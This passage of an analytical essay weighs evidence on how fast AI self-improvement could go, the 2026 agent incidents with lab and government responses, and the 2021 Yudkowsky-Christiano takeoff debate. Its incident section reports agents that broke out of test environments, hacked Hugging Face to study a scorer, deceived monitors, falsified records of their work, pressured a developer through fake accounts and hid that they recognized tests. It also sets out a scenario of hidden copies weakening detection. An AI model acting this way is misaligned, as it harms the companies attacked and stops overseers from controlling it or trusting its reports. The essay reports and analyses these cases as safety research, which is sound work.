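| All of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All of training, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

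Inputs have probably come closer to tripling each year. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Even so, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1, a range that includes both acceleration that soon dies out and an intelligence explosion within a year.

Better data would narrow this range only partly. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) found that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all gave a substantial chance that r is above 1, but none could rule out a lower value. Counting research papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting a lab's own staff and chips misses the academic work it builds on. The formula comes from economics, where it is applied to research workforces that grow by a few percent a year. A software intelligence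 explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed how any field responds to such an increase.

The published estimates also aren't independent. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, as did Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In the simple model from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. That is within the range but well above the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

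### How much research does a better model add?

In the r model, AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed once a machine can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

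The basic model assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort. Effort might grow by more, because the AI also gets smarter, or by less, because better software doesn't add chips for experiments. If each doubling of software quality multiplies effort by 2^s, the time ratio becomes 2^(1/r − s), and progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the required strength using the ECI. Across past models, each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep up the pace, or grow about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

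They put the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At 9%, s is about 0.56. If r were 1 and staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, about the same as in the r = 0.7 row of the first table.

Different assumptions could easily change this result in either direction. The survey figure was probably too high, and it measured labor, which is only part of research effort. If labor and compute matter equally, four times the labor gives twice the effort, or about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI barely helped. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while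 inputs triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a METR research note (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. One of the largest gaps in the data is how much labs spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't disclose the share itself. If that share is now substantial, research inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than the calibration assumes.

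### Experiments need chips

A lab can copy AI researchers much more quickly than it can add chips for their experiments. If more thinking can't make up for fewer experiments, the feedback loop will stall. Economists describe this with a formula that has an adjustable exponent, ρ:

research output = (½ labor^ρ + ½ compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is positive, labor can replace compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function behind the earlier labor-uplift estimates. When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute sets a ceiling that no amount of labor can break through. The table shows how much faster research gets if compute stays the same:

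| Value of ρ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times | none |
| close to 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson argues that METR's findings at Anthropic already rule out the strongest bottleneck views, because overall progress doubled mainly through extra labor. The last row shows one such view. A ρ of −1 allows software progress to double at most, but the earlier calculation from METR's result required it to rise 2.5- to 3-fold. The argument is weaker if Anthropic's researchers also got many more chips, as Tadepalli suspects.

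Anthropic's record can't be used to distinguish between the two middle rows, because at ten times the labor they differ by only about 15%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. At a thousand times the labor they differ threefold, so Davidson thinks a compute bottleneck could still appear later, and says this was always the most plausible version of the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor replaces compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that labor could replace compute, but a version that accounted for experiments having to grow with frontier models suggested that it couldn't. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms loosen the bottleneck by letting each chip run more of them. If ideas have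 to be tested near full scale, testing takes more compute as frontier models grow.

Some algorithms may also need more training compute before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases ability tenfold, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. If real algorithms behaved even partly like this, AI researchers could produce many good ideas that had to wait for new data centers, and a software-driven takeoff would then slow to the pace of construction.

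Labs could settle much of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Training runs take time

A better training algorithm doesn't improve the automated researchers until the lab trains a new model with it. If every doubling of software quality needed a new three-month run, ten doublings would take at least 30 months, however high r was.

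Labs can shorten this wait by using more efficient training to produce the same model sooner instead of a better model in the same time. Suppose a lab splits each doubling of efficiency evenly between faster training and better models, so that each run takes 71% as long as the one before. Ten runs would then take about ten months, and the last would take four days. But only half of the efficiency gain would improve the models, so the feedback would be weaker. Labs can also improve a finished model with more reinforcement learning, or rewrite the code that runs it so that more copies fit on the same chips.

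Training time would therefore slow a takeoff lasting a year or two but might not stop it. It is a much bigger obstacle to a takeoff lasting hours, because even the world's largest data center needs about ten days to train a model on the scale of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Data and work that is hard to check

AI can write its own mathematics problems, keep the answers that a computer confirms, and train on them, but there is no similar way to grade a ten-year research plan or the management of a huge computing cluster. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research depends on many skills like these, and that much of the data needed to teach them doesn't exist yet. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed suspects that a lab would need months of recordings, fail on its first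 attempt, and then need more time to learn how to use the data.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning tasks for frontier labs. He said that training a model to resist malicious instructions requires tasks written by people who are good at attacking models, and that there are a limited number of them to hire. He said going too fast will "just produce slop".

Davidson replies that people learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's driverless cars needed. If automated researchers found a similarly efficient way for AI to learn, a small amount of human data might be enough for each new skill. They could search for such a method using tasks that computers can grade. But Reed thinks that inventing a new way of learning is the kind of research that automated researchers will be worst at.

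METR's November update gives Reed's doubts some support, since staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. But labs already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Neither side can show how long an AI would take to find a more efficient way to learn.

This limit could also restrict what the feedback loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics and slow ones in messier work. Much of hacking belongs with the faster group, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Running a factory or persuading a government is harder to practice. An AI with such uneven abilities could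 be very dangerous and still lack much of what a takeover would require.

### The last human tasks

The work still left to people limits how much automation can speed up research, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do 1%, at most a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds more speed than automating all the earlier ones, but those tasks are also likely to be the hardest to automate.

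The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, which has been happening quickly. According to GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Preliminary evidence, according to the summary, suggests the feedback could overcome both hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns. But the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest, so automation may not continue at the same speed.

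AI's uneven skills could also make progress come in bursts. Suppose two processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total compute by just under half. Some processes also have a natural limit. If low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for acceleration for a while and then no longer does.

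Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but reaching the high apples requires a taller robot rather than more robots of the same height. A burst of discoveries by AI is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will last, unless the discoveries also make the next model better at research.

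### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects that these frictions will together make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The argument starts from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

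According to Lambert, agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without interfering with each other. Lambert also says that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. As a PhD student, Lambert saw great enthusiasm for AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

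Lambert also doubts that thousands of copies of a model can work usefully on one problem. The copies tend to suggest the same ideas. A researcher can gain a lot by managing three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Companies also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert expects people to keep making those decisions.

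The point about copies is a good reason not to count 10,000 copies as 10,000 researchers. It is a weaker argument against gains from better models, which could suggest different ideas and manage other agents themselves. Estimates of r come from decades in which software kept getting more complicated, so they already include the ordinary effects of complexity, and the complexity brake is not a separate limit to add to the r model. Lambert's conclusion holds only if those effects become much worse than before, or if r was below 1 all along.

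Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so the past year's fast progress doesn't refute the essay. The doubled pace at Anthropic fits Lambert's claim that AI will make the industry very good at improving existing methods. Lambert's forecast will be wrong if the pace keeps rising after those improvements run out.

### Has any limit appeared yet?

METR looked for obstacles that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year and found no clear one. Mowshowitz summarizes this as no observed bottlenecks and no strong diminishing returns. METR's finding is the most direct evidence available on limits, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found evidence against a compute bottleneck or just no sign of one so far. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

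A bottleneck such as the ρ = −0.2 case would be nearly undetectable at today's level of automation, so the finding is more informative about the next year than about what happens after full automation. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires r × s to stay above 1. A doubled pace does not establish this, because progress could level off at the doubled rate.

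METR's report persuaded Davidson that AI will automate AI research much sooner than expected, because a moderate rise in the ECI produced a large rise in useful research labor. The report had less effect on Davidson's view of what happens after that. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but says it "could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

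Revenue could also sustain progress if software improvements alone were not enough. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that with this loop included, progress can accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. But making chips and building facilities takes time, so the revenue loop matters for a takeoff lasting years rather than weeks.

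### How fast, and how far?

Davidson and Houlden put about a 60% chance on a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on it compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as chips and algorithms together have produced per year recently, but in this scenario it would come from software alone. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", which is sensible given how uncertain r is.

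The same equations provide little support for a takeoff lasting hours. In the basic model, the whole process can't be shorter than its first doubling. If the first takes three months, even an infinite r only makes each later doubling half as long as the one before, so the total approaches six months. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling takes only three hours, but it comes after ten months in which software has become 500,000 times as good. By then, the model assumes that AI can design, train and test its successor in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's version of the scenario therefore needs something outside the model, such as a single discovery that produces many doublings at once, or an AI that can rewrite itself without training runs.

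The equations also include no limit on progress. If r stays above 1, they produce infinitely good software within a finite time, a little over ten months at r = 2 and about 27 months at r = 1.2. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall. The earlier comparison between the human brain and a 10²⁷ FLOP training run suggests room for about ten doublings. But nobody knows whether AI research can reach the brain's efficiency, or how far past it software could go.

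## Has there been warning, and has anyone acted on it?

In the sudden-takeover scenario, people get only one clear sign of danger. Gradualists expect weaker systems to cause smaller incidents first, and people to respond to them. They could be right about the incidents and wrong about the response, so the events of 2026 need to be judged against each expectation separately.

### Agents that left their test environments

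The most serious incident began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises. About a third of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

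*'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage. Most of the agents stopped on July 12, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't notice until July 19, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters.

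OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood Research's Greenblatt investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would catch them cheating. Over 90% of the agents on the message board during the attack joined in, although they recognized it was out of bounds and unethical. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done.

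The agents did several things a takeover would require, such as coordinating in large numbers, deceiving a monitor and breaking into another company. But their aim was to pass a test, and the deception the investigators saw was directed at the scorer, not at people. The investigation covered only events up to July 13, so there is no independent account of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

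On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

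Even if the tests were badly designed, the incidents are a better guide to what happens inside a lab than to how released models behave, because hacking tests normally run without the safeguards that come with released models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main driver of the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A takeover that began in a lab would probably involve a model like that.

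How quickly anyone noticed matters as much as what the agents did:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software service | about May 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents turn a German programming wiki into a message board | May and June 2026 | September 2026 |
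| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 |

Three of the four cases took months to surface, which would be far too slow in a takeoff lasting weeks. The January case also shows that a lab can miss a warning in its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts left it out, and the company found it only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

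### Why later warnings could be harder to see

Tests give less warning when models can tell that they are being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers see misbehavior in 10% of them. If a later version recognizes 95%, testers see misbehavior in 1%. The model would appear ten times safer even though its behavior in real use had not changed.

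Models' ability to recognize tests is already a practical problem. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card", reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may have realized they were in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists models' ability to recognize tests among the limits of the company's safety case, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

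Recognizing tests can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests that presented real companies' systems as simulated. A model that has learned to treat unusual situations as tests might take less care when one is real.

A reassuring assessment can also go out of date as models become more capable, even without a new incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would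 detect a higher risk. The review was brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

If limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens with every better model. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. Cotra's impression was that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". More specifically, Cotra claims that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The copies could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find them, while the company handed over more of its work to AI.

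Cotra's sequence combines the two old views of takeoff. AI would improve gradually and everyone could see the early incidents, but incidents would stop being visible before the most dangerous stage. Cotra doubts that another warning this clear will come in time, because the July agents could probably have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

The first gradualist claim, that warnings occur, has nevertheless held up well. Agents broke into real companies while still too weak to take over anything, and the public learned of it. That would be surprising if the first sign of danger were the takeover itself. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with hostile aims would look weaker than it is, because the agents that got caught were not trying to look harmless to people.

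### What companies and governments did

Warnings before July had little effect, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The essay suggests that the July incidents drew attention partly because the labs stressed their importance.

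The reaction to the Hugging Face breach was much larger. OpenAI's Altman said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause had no obvious effect on the ECI, where GPT-6 Astra scored about on trend, but a paused run would mostly affect later models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

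Officials mostly asked questions. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data. Thirty House Democrats sent it 23 questions, and one of them, Greg Casar, called the reply insufficient. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and chaired a hearing on September 30, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, but the ban has not become law.

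The European Commission has moved more slowly. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It may also lack the authority, because some lawyers think the EU's AI law exempts this kind of testing as research, according to The Next Web's October article "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports".

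Labs have started letting outside evaluators work inside them, which is the change most likely to improve future warnings. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in September in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of AI research as the two reasons to slow down. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", though it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A request from METR led to the discovery of the January incident, which is some reason to think such access works.

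### How much time has this bought?

Anthropic has announced the largest voluntary slowdown that any lab has quantified. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to projects that include alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is a response to the general danger rather than to a particular failure at Anthropic.

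The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is small because research continues during the delay. If the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late sets research back by about two and a half days.

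Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones if labs kept to them throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

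| Wait before using a new model for research | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The model also relies on a very uncertain assumption about how strongly better AI speeds up research.

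Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Both assessments can be right. A lab three months ahead that releases its next model six weeks late could lose about half its lead but postpone the danger by only days. A company acting alone would give up a lot for little added safety, which helps explain why voluntary measures stay small even at labs where many employees reportedly consider the strongest unreleased models too unsafe to release. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

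The second gradualist claim, that warnings lead to action in proportion to the danger, has much less support. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the estimates above, Anthropic's two measures together would add about a tenth of a year, and only if it kept up the 14-day wait throughout. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would require an agreement with China.

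Anthropic's better security and 100 more people on alignment could reduce the danger even if they barely delay it. The response may also be adequate for the models of July 2026, if METR is right that their risk was low. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September, a group of agents as misaligned as the July ones could take over much of the internet, and the new measures would delay that date by a few weeks at most. Governments would have time to turn their inquiries into rules if takeoff lasted several years, but if it lasted months, the first binding limits might arrive after the systems they were meant to restrain.

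## What did the two sides predict in 2021, and what happened?

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several months arguing about how takeoff would go. Enough time has passed to score some of their predictions.

### How the exchanges began

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had been debating Yudkowsky, asked him to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky typed a running commentary on it in an online chat, and Christiano then joined to argue back. Cotra took part in further sessions that month, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind joined in November.

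Both sides expected AI to improve itself very quickly eventually, but they disagreed about what would come just before. In the September sessions, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky all accepted that an AI able to "foom" (improve itself to superintelligence) in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky thought the two-hour system might follow soon after the two-year one. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve each year. At that rate, about 13 years would separate the two systems, so the slower one would take off long before anyone could build the faster one.

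Christiano thought AI would develop like an industry, with many companies making small, fairly predictable improvements. Yudkowsky thought it could develop like an invention, with one group finding something that everyone else had missed. In his commentary, he objected that Christiano's view ruled out secrets, because it implied that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to powerful AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano later agreed that something like this was a "load-bearing assumption".

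### Go, GPT-3, the atomic bomb and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's favorite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano answered that Go programs had improved at a steady rate from 1980 to 2015, and that the first AlphaGo was only a little ahead of that trend. The next version was much further ahead. By DeepMind's ratings, it was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten after allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings.

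Ten years is a jump by any reasonable standard. Christiano argued that a well-funded lab could leap ahead in Go because very few people had been working on it, and that this would be much harder in a crowded field. Yudkowsky replied that people can always find a measure afterward that makes a surprise look predictable, and that he didn't remember anyone in the field predicting AlphaGo's victory a year in advance. A comment under the transcript of their discussion supports his view that the victory was a surprise. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave AI about a 30% chance of beating a top player in 2016, then raised it to 90% after DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional.

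Commenters had a similar argument about GPT-3. One reader plotted language models' scores on a standard text-prediction test and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the trend had not let anyone predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, such as learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Both were right, because models' abilities can improve unevenly even when their prediction scores improve smoothly.

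Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor as an example of a threshold. Each split atom causes k further splits on average, and he pointed out that a reaction with k = 0.999 behaves completely differently from one with k = 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. In simple models of research feedback, self-improving AI has a similar threshold. But a round in a reactor takes a fraction of a second, while a new generation of AI has so far taken months, so it might take years to see that an AI was just past the threshold.

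Christiano called the atomic bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible" for AI. Building it still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. The first bombs were not yet a big improvement in destruction per dollar.

Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers had built no earlier prototypes "that flew but 80% slower". Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry during that time.

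Since then, language models have developed much more like the industry Christiano described, with huge budgets, frequent releases and several companies close together in capability. This doesn't rule out an invention from outside the mainstream taking the lead, but none has so far.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. But Yudkowsky expected fairly normal trends until shortly before the end of the world, so both sides would often make the same forecast by extrapolating those trends. A bet that paid Yudkowsky only at the end would be useless to him. Christiano thought that someone who claimed the past as a success for his worldview should be able to predict what would happen next. Yudkowsky answered that he could hardly think of any event that he would give more than a 75% chance and Christiano less than 25%.

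In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a new result counted against Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and its average score was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. In the transcript of their discussion, Christiano replies that few people had worked on the benchmark and that earlier programs had probably improved by a factor of two to four per year. He put the probability of an event like this at around 10%. He said a big commercial application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in a field few people were working on.

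Both positions are reasonable, but together they make the predictions hard to score. Someone who gives each of many possible jumps a 10% chance should expect some to happen. A single jump is evidence against their forecasts only if a rival gave it a much higher chance beforehand, and Yudkowsky rarely gave numbers.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each, split over two sessions of four and a half hours. In the comments on the September transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they gave different probabilities for an AI winning gold at the IMO. Christiano first put the chance at about 1% by 2024 and below 4% by the end of 2025. After looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, Christiano raised the 2025 estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave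 about 8% on a similar question, close to Christiano's revised estimate.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Yudkowsky would get credit only if an AI built before the contest reached gold level under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. A silver or bronze would not count. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, with the hardest problem chosen by a rule that usually picked problem 6. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

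In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Even with another point, they would not have met the terms, because they needed days for some of the work.

A year later, OpenAI and Google each announced that its experimental language model had solved five problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the company's model worked in the same two sessions as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

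There was some dispute about what counted. Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had written of an AI built before the contest. Traders in a prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued about whether a newer model could qualify by taking the 2024 exam. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest could now settle the bet, and later added details:

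- Partial credit wouldn't count.
- A lab couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems.
- A lab couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
- Christiano would accept a lab's own grading if it looked defensible.

Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% if AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Manifold closed the market on December 9, 2025. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

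Yudkowsky therefore won the main bet, but the 4% event, an AI solving the hardest problem, didn't happen. No AI solved problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest that year because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Neither DeepMind system solved problem 3.

### How far should the result move a reader?

An event changes the relative credibility of two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, a ratio of 2 to 1, so a reader who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and his weight would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

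The bet justifies raising the weight on Yudkowsky's view to two-thirds at most, and there are good reasons to raise it less. If we use Christiano's 10% for the looser deadline, the weight would be 62%. Neither of them had thought about the question for long. One commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's relative weight by only 1.05, which would raise his share from 50% to 51%, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Yudkowsky also chose this question from several that Christiano offered, which gave him an advantage.

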